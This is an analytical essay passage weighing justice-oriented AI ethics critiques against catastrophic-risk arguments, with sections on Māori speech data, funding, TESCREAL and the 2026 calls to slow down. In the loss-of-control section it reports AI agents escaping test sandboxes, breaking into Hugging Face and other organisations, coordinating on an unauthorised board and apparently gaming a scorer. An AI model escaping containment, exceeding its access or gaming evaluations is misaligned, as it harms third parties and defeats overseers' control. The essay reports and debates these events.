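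A speech recogniser learns from recordings paired with the words spoken. In 2018 Te Hiku asked Māori speakers to read sentences aloud on a website and ran a competition between community groups. In ten days about 2,500 people recorded some 200,000 phrases, a little over 300 hours of speech. The team used the recordings to train DeepSpeech, a free program from Mozilla.

Engineers usually measure the result by the word error rate,

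WER = (S + D + I)/N,

where N is the number of words actually spoken, S the number the program replaced with a wrong word, D the number it left out and I the number it added. Te Hiku's first model reportedly got 86% of words right. In 2024 the chip maker NVIDIA, whose software Te Hiku had since adopted, gave figures of 92% for te reo Māori and 82% for speech that mixes it with English.

If those percentages are one minus the word error rate, a person checking the transcript of an hour of talk (9,000 words at 150 words a minute) would have about 1,260 errors to correct with the first model and 720 with the later one. Mixed speech, which is common among bilingual people, would produce about 1,620. The percentages come from the developer and its supplier, and a model that does well on read sentences may do worse on an old recording of an elder.

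#### Who controls the recordings

Te Hiku wrote a licence for the recordings based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, under which it looks after the data on behalf of the people who gave it and approves only uses that benefit Māori. It turned down Lionbridge, an American company that wanted to buy Māori speech data, because Te Hiku's leaders did not want a foreign company to sell the language back to the people whose grandparents had been beaten for speaking it.

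The project has also produced a transcription service and a pronunciation app for learners. New Zealand's government awarded it a research grant of NZ$13 million over seven years. The grant gave the team time to build up its own engineering staff, but it also means that Māori control of the technology has depended partly on state funding.

Te Hiku's guardianship licence kept its own archive out of other companies' hands, but did not stop them from building a rival speech recogniser with speech they found online. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recogniser trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet. Its published breakdown listed 1,381 hours as Māori, more than four times as much as Te Hiku's volunteers had recorded in their ten days. Te Hiku objected that nobody had asked Māori for permission.

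Masakhane, a network of African language researchers founded in 2019, chose to make its data and code open. In "Participatory Research for Low-Resourced Machine Translation" (2020), its members reported translation results for more than 30 African languages, with human evaluations for about a third of them. People without formal training in the field took part as translators, evaluators and authors. Openness lets a student in one country build on work done in another without asking permission, but it also lets a large company use that work without contributing anything in return.

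Neither approach settles which languages get attention. Segun and colleagues warn that companies may favour the African languages with the largest markets and so create a new hierarchy among them. Volunteers can work on a language that has no commercial value, but only if enough of its speakers have the time and an internet connection.

### Creole technologies and techno-solutionism

Mohamed and colleagues hope that such projects will become "creole technologies", the historian David Edgerton's term for technologies put to a distinctive use far from where they began. Corrugated iron, for example, came from industrial Britain and became an ordinary roofing material in poor cities around the world. Te Hiku likewise adapted a general-purpose program to a tribal archive.

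The comparison also shows how AI differs from older borrowed technologies. A sheet of iron keeps out the rain even if its manufacturer has closed, but an AI project can rely on continued support from its suppliers. Mozilla stopped developing DeepSpeech after cutting jobs in 2020, and a project that depends on NVIDIA's chips and software is subject to NVIDIA's prices and decisions. Local people can adapt such a system even if they cannot maintain all of it themselves.

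The usual charge against AI projects with social aims is techno-solutionism, or offering a technical fix for a social problem. Te Hiku was already broadcasting in te reo Māori and collecting elders' recordings, and its transcription program sped up one part of that work. The charge would be a serious objection if Te Hiku had offered the program as a way to save the language, because te reo declined as a result of what happened in schools and homes, and transcription software cannot give children people to speak it with.

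The charge is stronger against projects that start with the technology, including much of the "AI for Good" work that Mohamed and colleagues criticise. Segun and colleagues cite tools that women created for survivors of gender-based violence, such as HerSafeSpace in Nigeria and Zuzi in South Africa, but report no figures on whether the tools help.

Local control does not make every system worth building. Segun and colleagues discuss predictive policing and AI credit scoring, which could misjudge people in economies where much work is informal. Training such systems on African data would remove one source of error, but the researchers advise against using them even then, because they doubt that AI can make such social predictions well enough.

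## Does attention to catastrophic risk distract from present injustice?

Justice-oriented critics had long feared that talk of catastrophe would push their own subjects aside, and the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which left out bias and the environment, looks like an example. Their reasoning, usually called the distraction argument, runs as follows:

1. Attention, money and political will are limited.
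2. Talk of catastrophe draws them away from the harm AI does now.
3. Present harms are certain and fall mainly on marginalised people, while catastrophe is speculative.
4. So people who treat AI's dangers mainly as a threat of catastrophe make injustice worse.

The argument depends on both the second and third premises. If catastrophe were likely, it might be right to move money towards preventing it. If nobody moved any money or attention, a speculative worry would take nothing from marginalised people.

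### The open letters of 2023

On 28 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risk, published a letter asking laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) quotes the signatories asking whether people should "risk loss of control of our civilization". They added that unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions.

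The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021), the paper that preceded Gebru's departure from Google. Three days after the letter, Gebru and her co-authors replied in a statement on the website of DAIR (2023), the research institute she had founded. They supported a few of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but objected that it addressed none of the harms AI companies were already causing: the exploitation of workers, the taking of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They called it dangerous to be distracted by "a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse", and blamed longtermism, a philosophy concerned with the far future, for the letter's priorities.

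They wanted laws that would make companies document their training data and answer for what their products do. They agreed that technology leaders should not decide alone, but did not want academics to decide either. They wanted others to be heard, including workers traumatised by filtering chatbots' output and migrants facing automated border controls. Margaret Mitchell, a co-author, put the objection more sharply in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

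In May, more than 350 researchers, executives and others signed a second public warning, a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023). The signatories included the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which made critics more suspicious. A *Nature* editorial that year argued that doomsday talk encouraged countries to race each other and let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

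In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) turned such complaints into a formal argument. They asked whether each of four supposed effects of talk about extinction happens, whether the talk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

| Supposed effect | Main answer |
|---|---|
| More hype and investment | ChatGPT attracted the investment, and worry about extinction grew afterwards |
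| Executives dominate policy debates and argue for self-regulation | Executives already had money and power, and in industries such as tobacco they have usually played risks down |
| Companies steer debate towards future risks | Companies also react to present harms that damage their brands, as Google did when it took Gemini's image generator offline over inaccurate and biased pictures |
| Politicians legislate for future AI | California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk |

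They conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, though they acknowledge some trade-offs. For example, removing bias and toxicity from training data may look urgent to someone worried about present harms and useless to someone worried about extinction.

Several of these answers depend on one or two examples from 2023 and 2024. Risto Uuk, the second author, also worked at the Future of Life Institute, which had published the pause letter. The comparison with tobacco is the weakest of the four, since cigarette makers did not warn that their product might kill everyone. But critics who say that talk of extinction *causes* these effects need to give some evidence, and the editorials and interviews that Swoboda and colleagues examined offered little.

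### Public attention

The best test so far concerns ordinary readers. In "Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms" (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi report three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick convenient results afterwards. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms, or emphasised its benefits.

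Headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Overall, participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the second premise, in which a reader who starts to worry about extinction stops worrying about bias.

The experiments tell us much less about institutions than about individuals. Someone filling in a questionnaire can be very worried about two things at once, but a minister with time for one bill has to choose, as does a foundation with a fixed budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open what happens to agenda-setting, funding and regulators' attention. It contrasts them with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas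 can make documented harms less visible. Reading a few headlines in an experiment also differs from following months of news coverage.

In 2023, Erich Grunewald looked for evidence outside the laboratory that concern about extinction distracts from AI ethics. According to Swoboda and colleagues, he found that Google searches related to AI ethics had held steady or risen while that concern grew, and that AI ethics organisations were still receiving money.

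Trends like these can support both sides. Suppose newspapers print 100 articles a month on the dangers of AI, 10 of them about catastrophe. A year later they print 150, of which 45 are about catastrophe. Articles on present harms have risen from 90 to 105, but their share has fallen from 90% to 70%. A safety researcher can cite the rise in number, and a critic can cite the fall in share. But the second premise depends on how many articles on present harms would have appeared if nobody had mentioned catastrophe, and neither of them knows that number.

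### Money

Published funding figures for the two fields count different things, so they allow only a rough comparison. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), for years the largest charitable funder of safety research, gave it about $46 million in 2023, by one estimate. In early 2025 it offered roughly $40 million more for technical work. In November 2023, ten foundations promised more than $200 million for AI in the public interest. In October 2025, ten foundations, including some of the same ones, launched Humanity AI with $500 million to spend over five years.

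Humanity AI's average of $100 million a year has to cover education, culture, democracy and work, so only part of it can reach researchers who study fairness or coloniality. The safety figures exclude companies' spending on their own safety teams and the initial £100 million Britain put into what became its AI Safety Institute. All these figures are at least a year old, and safety funding has probably grown since. Still, they are not evidence that foundations abandoned work on present harms once catastrophe became a popular subject.

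Donations to AI safety also may not reduce funding for fairness work. Open Philanthropy's other causes include malaria and farm animal welfare. If its staff had never worried about AI, they would more likely have spent the $46 million on those causes than on fairness work such as auditing hospital software.

Inside companies, the two kinds of work compete more directly because the same management sets both budgets. But management can also put product development ahead of both. Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in March 2023, and OpenAI disbanded its team on controlling superhuman AI in May 2024. Swoboda and colleagues cite a figure of $25.2 billion for investment in generative AI in 2023, about 550 times what Open Philanthropy spent on safety that year.

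### Political will

The second premise looks strongest when applied to political will, because legislators trade one law for another. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* describes one such trade proposed in the United States. Senator Ted Cruz and the AI industry wanted a federal law to override state AI laws. Two influential writers, Dean Ball and Anton Leicht, urged safety advocates to accept a broad override in return for federal rules on the most capable models.

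Most American AI laws come from the states, including Colorado's on algorithmic discrimination. In a deal to override state laws in exchange for federal safety rules, safety advocates could have gained protection against catastrophe by giving up other people's protection against present harms, depending on which state laws were exempt. Transformer's Shakeel Hashim opposed the deal, partly because it would vindicate critics who consider safety advocates too close to industry. He suggested offering to override state laws only on the narrow subjects that the federal rules would cover.

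Leicht's reasoning also shows that safety advocates fear being crowded out themselves. He expected worries about children and jobs to overwhelm worries about frontier AI as the public paid more attention, so he wanted a deal first. The California governor's veto may be an example of such crowding out, since one of the governor's reasons was that a bill about the largest models overlooked smaller, specialised systems that might do as much harm.

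Talking less about catastrophe does not automatically help people who suffer present harms. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* reports that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent artificial general intelligence (AI that can do whatever people can) "a distraction". The administration he served had also told its AI institute's research partners to drop "AI fairness". Britain fits the critics' argument better, because its renamed AI Security Institute gave up work on bias but kept its work on dangerous capabilities. Even there, ministers talked mainly about crime and national security, not extinction.

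### How speculative is loss of control?

Present harms have named victims and, in cases like the health-care algorithm, measured effects, while loss of control was for a long time mostly theoretical. "The Fallacy of AI Functionality" (2022), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, argues that people who fear systems will pursue the wrong goal assume that companies can make them pursue any goal reliably. Companies often cannot do this. Toronto, for example, used a program to predict when its beaches were safe for swimming. Its developer claimed over 90% accuracy, but the beaches stayed open on most of the days when the water was unsafe. Raji and colleagues want regulators to ask first whether a product works.

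Gebru still held this view in 2026, when she said in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* that executives were marketing "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent. But by then AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) had broken into the computers of real organisations.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their ability to carry out cyberattacks escaped the closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. In August, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Anthropic's models had also broken into three organisations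 during badly configured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported that July in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

These incidents make the third premise somewhat less speculative. Swoboda and colleagues quote Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, who asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice a dangerous AI and turn it off. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI worked out only on 20 July, a week after it ended, that its agents had probably carried it out.

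The incidents also complicate Raji and colleagues' point, because they show that a system can be both capable and unreliable. The agents were capable enough to get into another company's systems, but they were also defective products, because nobody had asked them to go there.

Critics can reply that the failure was human. Reboot Democracy's *The Halitosis of Our Times* describes the Hugging Face incident as a chain of poor human decisions and argues for treating AI as engineering instead of mythology. This correction is useful if it leads to better sandboxes, but it does less to show that catastrophe is unlikely. Swoboda and colleagues point out that one can trace almost any technological accident to a human failing, so blaming people does little to show how bad the next accident might be. Companies that failed to contain their agents in July could fail again with more capable ones.

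The incidents provide little evidence about whether AI could cause human extinction. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test's scorer worked, which resembles the cleaning robot that games its reward more than it resembles hostility to people. Nothing in the incident shows that agents could survive a determined effort to shut them down, or cause mass death with stolen access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a September essay that such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, according to AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026). Amodei sells the technology, but he also sees it before the public does. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* calls the probability of extinction unquantifiable and percentages such as 10% guesswork.

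But a risk that cannot be quantified is not necessarily small. Suppose a government can fund one of two programmes. The first will certainly save 1,000 lives. The second will slightly lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people. The second would save 8,000 lives on average if it lowered that chance by one in a million, but only 80 if it lowered it by one in 100 million. Nobody knows which figure is closer, so the government cannot decide by comparing expected lives saved, or by calling the risk "speculative". A justice-oriented critic might also refuse to add up lives this way, arguing that a government has a particular duty to people its own institutions are harming.

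### Two replies from the safety side

One reply to the critics is that catastrophe would also strike the people they speak for, and probably first. The Covid pandemic supports this for disasters short of extinction. By the start of 2022, only about one in ten people in low-income countries had received a vaccine dose, compared with a large majority in rich countries. The harm from an engineered pandemic or a long failure of the power grid would probably be unequal in the same way. So preventing catastrophe can be a matter of justice. This reply does not establish how much of a budget should go to prevention, or answer DAIR's complaint that the people most at risk have no say in setting priorities. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms can themselves raise the risk of catastrophe.

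Another reply is that one regulation can serve both aims, as the European Union's AI Act does by covering both safety and bias. Its high-risk category includes safety software that helps run an electricity supply and software that public authorities use to decide who may have benefits or health care. Makers of both kinds must check their training data for bias, make it possible for a person to stop the system, and report serious incidents. These include deaths, severe disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The same duties would therefore apply to a power-grid controller that disabled its own off switch and to a public health service's version of the cost algorithm.

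The rules for the most capable general-purpose models treat the two aims differently. The Act's definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights, but the code of practice that companies can follow to show compliance singles out four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. An early draft of the code had put large-scale discrimination on the main list. Although the Act covers both kinds of harm, its duties for these models have applied since August 2025, while its duties for high-risk systems, including the checks for bias, do not apply yet.

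Other laws do not try to address both. California's law on frontier AI, which the same governor signed in 2025, defines catastrophic risk by a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. A hospital algorithm that passes over thousands of patients falls outside that definition. Legislators need a second law to regulate such algorithms, and if they pass one, the omission is no objection to the first.

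### The calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which has 1,171 signatures. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and advance beyond people's ability to control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to slow progress deliberately, but they did not ask for an immediate halt.

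On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, accused the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Ghaffary's *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* reported that his posts had more than 100 million views within days. In an essay on 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower AI development and promised to give outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic's systems. OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same. WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reported that Altman also delayed OpenAI's stock-market listing until 2027, citing safety.

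Safety researchers themselves disagreed about how far to go. Amodei still rejected a full pause in a second essay, published at the end of November. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wanted a full pause as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown with China.

Justice-oriented critics responded in different ways. Gebru called it "regulatory capture", in which companies shape the rules meant to restrain them. She said they were lobbying for self-regulation to avoid liability under existing laws. The US vice-president, JD Vance, was also suspicious. In TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*, he compared the companies' requests for regulation to a Trojan horse. If the companies are asking for government rules, self-regulation is only part of what they want, but capture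 remains possible because they can help to write those rules.

In *Who Is AI Risk For?*, Domino and Weedon (2026) object that the warnings present risk as an objective property of models. They argue that people choose which dangers to name and measure, and that a technical description of risk favours technical remedies over rights and compensation. Their argument could hold even if every warning about loss of control were correct. For example, if an AI agent steals a clinic's records, the patients need someone to hold responsible as well as a better sandbox.

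The AI Now Institute responded largely through the press. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, distinguished real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims" and pointed to established methods of risk assessment, according to the institute's *Press Archives*. Her colleague Boyan Milanov attributed the agents' behaviour to companies that had not followed standard cybersecurity practice. On 19 October the institute also co-hosted a People's AI Assembly in New York, where Mayor Zohran Mamdani and other speakers discussed data centre expansion and how the public could regain control over AI.

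Some activists refuse to choose between the two kinds of danger. In The Progressive's *We Must Rise To Meet the AI Threat* (2026), two longtime social justice campaigners argue that AI could speed up war, surveillance, inequality and authoritarianism, and they take the test break-ins as seriously as safety researchers do. They propose a moratorium on new computing capacity for training the largest models until there are enforceable standards for safety, transparency and environmental protection. Common Dreams' *The AI Emergency Is Already Here*, which shares some wording with the Progressive article, adds human extinction to the list of dangers.

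People could support a moratorium like this for very different reasons. A resident might worry about water, for example, and a researcher about superintelligence. But it would not correct any system already in use. A hospital could keep ranking patients by cost, and a company could keep sending distressing text to poorly paid workers, without building another data centre.

The September debate also revived the question of who counts as an expert. Emily Bender, who also co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", complained about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle", as quoted in Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. She objected that broadcasters treated people from the industry as authorities whether they praised AI or feared it, and left critics in the "sceptics box". Her complaint is about whom broadcasters consult, which the headline experiments did not test, so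 it could be right even if headlines about catastrophic risk made no reader less worried about present harms.

Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, would give the decision to a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both companies and national governments. Gebru, Bender, McMillan-Major and Mitchell, who wrote "Stochastic Parrots", made a similar request in 2023 when they asked for gig workers and content moderators to have a say. The assembly's members would still have to learn about AI from other people, and most of the people who have seen the newest models work for the companies that make them.

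## Objections to the ideology and funding of each side

In 2023 Gebru and her co-authors blamed longtermism for the letter that asked AI companies to pause. In "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024), she and the philosopher Émile Torres argued more broadly that the wish to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and the fear that it will kill everyone come from the same ideas, and that these ideas descend from eugenics. Torres had been a longtermist for years before turning against the movement.

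### The TESCREAL argument

"TESCREAL" is an acronym for seven overlapping movements, which Torres explained at an event with Gebru. The transcript is Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*

- **Transhumanism:** people should use technology to enhance their bodies and minds radically.
- **Extropianism:** the first organised transhumanist movement, which emerged around 1990.
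- **Singularitarianism:** AI will improve itself until it far exceeds human intelligence.
- **Cosmism:** people should colonise space and re-engineer the universe.
- **Rationalism:** a community that tries to reason better, founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky.
- **Effective altruism:** a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, using evidence and calculation.
- **Longtermism:** the value of what we do now depends mostly on its effects in the far future.

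Early eugenicists, following Francis Galton, wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children. Some then imagined going beyond humanity altogether. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and became president of the British Eugenics Society in 1959. Genetic engineering later offered a way to change people within a single generation. Gebru and Torres call this the second wave of eugenics and place modern transhumanism in it.

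People such as Ben Goertzel connect these movements to AI. Goertzel, a cosmist, co-edited the first book on AGI in 2007 and hoped to create "post-human" minds. In Gebru's account, members and backers of these movements then founded or funded DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. She sees the promise of utopia and the warning of apocalypse as closely related, because the same people tend to offer both. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary of the paper, Gebru and Torres also argue that companies use the language of safety to avoid answering for the harm their products already do.

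This argument combines a historical claim about where the pursuit of AGI came from, a moral claim about longtermism, and an engineering claim about testing. Each could be true even if the other two were false.

### History, morality and engineering

Parts of the historical claim are well documented. Huxley's career connects transhumanism to eugenics, and in 2023 the philosopher Nick Bostrom apologised for a racist email he had sent to an extropian mailing list in the 1990s. The connection between transhumanism and AI research is looser. According to Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that machines might come to dominate people. That was about three decades before the extropians organised. Gebru herself says that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of today's methods, came from outside the bundle. Google and Microsoft, which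 paid for much of the work, also had a commercial motive.

The moral objection is that weighing possible future lives against present ones would justify almost any harm to people alive today. Torres cites an estimate that 10^58 people could live in the future. If so, an action that lowers the risk of losing that future by one in 10^40 saves 10^18 lives on average, over 100 million times the number of people now alive. Torres left the movement partly because of reading about earlier utopian movements that reasoned in a similar way and became violent.

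Brennan answers in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that longtermists mostly treat such results as paradoxes to solve, that Torres has found little evidence of anyone acting on them, and that nobody rearranges a whole life around a one-in-a-billion chance. But Gebru remembers someone from an effective altruism conference telling her more than ten years ago that even a tiny chance of extinction made AI the most important problem to work on. The calculation is a strong objection to a strict form of longtermism, but one conversation and some thought experiments do not establish how safety researchers choose their work.

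The engineering claim does not depend on anybody's beliefs. In the abstract reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, Gebru and Torres argue that engineers can evaluate a system with a specific application, but not an undefined system such as AGI. Suppose a hospital buys a program to read chest X-rays. Testers try it on 1,000 X-rays drawn at random from those it will handle, and it makes no dangerous errors. They can then be 95% confident that its rate of dangerous errors is below about 0.3%, because

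(1 − 0.003)^1000 ≈ 0.05,

so a program with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing. The calculation works only because the testers know which cases the program will meet. If people use a chatbot for medicine, law, chemistry and whatever else occurs to them, nobody can draw a random sample of its future uses, and 1,000 good answers set no such limit.

Definitions of AGI do not specify what it would be used for. OpenAI's charter, quoted in Globaïa's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, describes AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* notes that people can still dispute which tasks count and which humans set the standard.

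Even if the engineering claim is right, some tests of a general-purpose model are useful. The hospital could test a chatbot on its own X-rays, and a laboratory can check whether a model helps people make weapons. Such tests can reveal particular dangers, though they don't certify that the model is safe for everything. Gebru and Torres would rather engineers built systems with a well-defined scope. Those would be easier to test, but the health-care algorithm had a narrow purpose and still did harm.

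Safety researchers largely share this worry about testing. They add that a capable system might behave well during tests and differently later, so even testing it on a good sample of its future uses would not be enough. The engineering claim is the best supported of the three and the one the two sides disagree about least.

### The culture of AI safety

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) study some of the same people without tracing them to eugenics. They ask how the AI safety community forms and sustains itself, using the concept of "epistemic culture", the practices through which a group produces knowledge and decides what to accept. They examine the community's web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions.

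They illustrate recruitment with a hypothetical student who they say closely resembles real ones. She joins a university club, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and follows online debates about how to do the most good. She then takes a job building language models and spends her evenings reading safety papers on the same forums. One community has now shaped her career choice, her reading and her friendships.

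Funding sped up the field's growth. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, later convicted of fraud, paid for organisations, research and media projects through his foundation's Future Fund. The fund dissolved when his exchange went bankrupt that November, but the community continued without it. Prizes let newcomers contribute, and the prize topics indicate which questions the funders consider important. An EA Forum page lists several prizes, including $250,000 for new safety benchmarks and $25,000 for essays on automating wisdom and philosophy.

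Ahmed and colleagues conclude that these activities reinforce one another and fuse the community's moral convictions with its claims to knowledge. Members then take both into companies, universities and governments. In a later podcast, *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed argued that the community keeps renewing its sense of urgency, partly through fear that China will build AGI before the United States.

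Much of this field-building is open and fairly ordinary. The EA Forum has a public page on "building the field of AI safety", and other disciplines also recruit students and award prizes. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by building institutions outside universities, safety researchers avoided some of academia's problems but may also have lost some of its strengths. Ahmed and colleagues deliberately did not examine other communities, so their study cannot show that AI safety is more closed than, say, AI ethics.

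What the study does give is a reason to discount agreement within the community. Suppose n people forecast when AGI will arrive, all with equally large typical errors, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of ρ. Their average is then only as accurate as the average of

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. For 100 people and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two. People who read the same forums probably do have correlated errors, so a hundred of them agreeing is much weaker evidence than it looks. But the formula gives no hint of whether they are too worried or not worried enough.

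### Replies from the safety side

The ρ in that formula is a correlation. Galton, a eugenicist, developed the idea while studying heredity, and Karl Pearson, another eugenicist, put it into its modern form. DAIR's page about the TESCREAL paper links to an article on how eugenics shaped statistics. Fairness researchers nevertheless use correlation to expose discrimination, and nobody thinks its origins make their results false.

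The same reasoning applies to AI safety. Even if Gebru and Torres are right about every historical connection, it does not follow that loss of control is impossible or that research on it is harmful. This reply concerns only the inference from history and does not affect the moral or the engineering claim.

Critics can answer that an inherited assumption may still have an influence. "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" (2023), by researchers at Microsoft, first took its definition of intelligence from a 1994 newspaper statement that also asserted differences in average IQ between racial groups. That was a good reason to examine the definition. But the definition covers reasoning, planning and learning quickly, and does not mention race, so the objection has to be about whether it describes intelligence well.

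Some longtermists deny that transhumanism and eugenics are connected. *Noticing the skulls longtermism edition* calls it "farcical" to equate them, but concedes that the movement has problems of gender and racial imbalance. However, transhumanism and eugenics can be related without being the same, and Huxley belonged to both movements.

The moral claim has a different weakness, since people can work on AI safety without being longtermists. Most of the papers Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed, for example, are about ordinary reliability. People can even argue for preventing extinction by counting only the 8 billion people now alive, and the disagreement is then over the size of the risk. Brennan likewise thinks Torres and the longtermists disagree mainly about facts.

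Brennan finds the label useful for explaining Silicon Valley to outsiders. Yudkowsky wants AI research stopped indefinitely and the investor Marc Andreessen wants it to go faster, but both assume that AI will largely determine the future. Brennan objects that Torres writes as if anyone who holds one of the seven views holds them all, when many people worry about AI without wanting to colonise space. Gebru and Torres make a similar qualification themselves, according to Jaiswal, but a label for a "bundle" makes that qualification easy to forget.

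### Häggström's account of the quarrel

In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2024) reports that calls for the other side to withdraw came overwhelmingly from AI ethicists, although he had expected each community to accuse the other of stealing attention. In his experience, safety researchers seldom objected to the ethicists' work and mostly resented being told to stop talking about extinction. He says his own sympathies lie with safety.

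The pattern may be real, but one can dismiss people without asking them to be quiet. Gebru complains that when CNN asked Hinton about her concerns, he treated them as minuscule compared with his own.

Häggström thinks the dispute depends on whether the danger is real. He argues that machines could become far better than people at whatever it takes to gain power, that this could happen fairly soon, and that such machines might have goals that conflict with human welfare. He thinks critics should answer these premises, and he dismisses much of the TESCREAL paper as "grievance archaeology". He is right that no fact about Huxley or Bankman-Fried is relevant to any of the three premises, so his objection applies to how critics use the historical claim. His essay also weakens the moral claim, because he now prefers to argue from the danger to people alive today. He does not object to the engineering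 claim, and he writes that nobody has yet presented a convincing plan for aligning such machines.

He also accuses Gebru and Torres of misleading quotation. They quote Hinton as saying that machines smarter than people are a more serious threat than bias, but leave out the end of his sentence, where he says that bias and discrimination need urgent attention.

Häggström agrees with some of Torres's account of the history. He agrees that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a warning about extinction from AI and kept racing to develop it, and that safety researchers long avoided any talk of slowing down because they feared looking like Luddites.

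His essay is weakest when he speculates about why ethicists dismiss the danger. He suggests, for example, that people who see politics as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups struggle to make sense of a threat that would kill everyone equally. Like Gebru and Torres, he is explaining a belief by its origin, and his explanation has the same defect. He justifies it by saying that ethicists rarely give reasons, but Raji and colleagues had given one two years earlier when they argued that companies often cannot make their systems work as intended.

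### Technology companies' money in ethics research

Ethics and fairness researchers have funders too. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020) compares technology companies with the tobacco industry, which paid for research partly to improve its image and to steer scientists away from the dangers of smoking. Abdalla and Abdalla counted grants and awards from 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, to computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. A wider count also included student fellowships and past employment. The percentages below cover only professors whose funding they could determine.

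| Professors | Grant or award from a technology company | Any financial tie |
|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 52% | 84% |
| Working on AI | 58% | 88% |
| With at least one paper on AI ethics | 58% | 97% |

The second-to-last row matters as much as the last, which people usually quote, because professors who wrote about ethics were no more likely to have received a grant than AI professors in general. That suggests the whole discipline depends on industry, and gives little sign that companies made a special effort to fund ethicists. The sample is also small. Of 49 professors with an ethics paper, 19 had received a grant, 14 had not, and the funding of 16 was unknown, so the share with a grant could be anywhere from 39% to 71%.

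Google funded FAccT, one of the field's conferences, in all three years examined, and Microsoft and Facebook each funded it in two. Google also told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their papers, according to internal documents that Reuters obtained in 2020.

Like justice-oriented critics, Abdalla and Abdalla complain that so much fairness research treats social problems as technical ones. They think industry money helps to explain this, but they did not compare the conclusions of funded and unfunded papers, so they cannot confirm this from their figures. They also stress that four elite universities cannot represent all of academia, and they do not claim that companies set out to corrupt anyone. They disclose that one of them had interned at Google.

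Justice-oriented researchers have compromising connections too. "Decolonial AI" had two co-authors who worked at DeepMind, one of the companies Gebru associates with the TESCREAL bundle. DAIR started in 2021 with money from several foundations, including the Ford Foundation, whose co-founder Henry Ford had published antisemitic propaganda in his newspaper in the 1920s. It would be unreasonable to infer from this funding that DAIR's research is antisemitic.

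### Do justice-oriented critics underrate AI?

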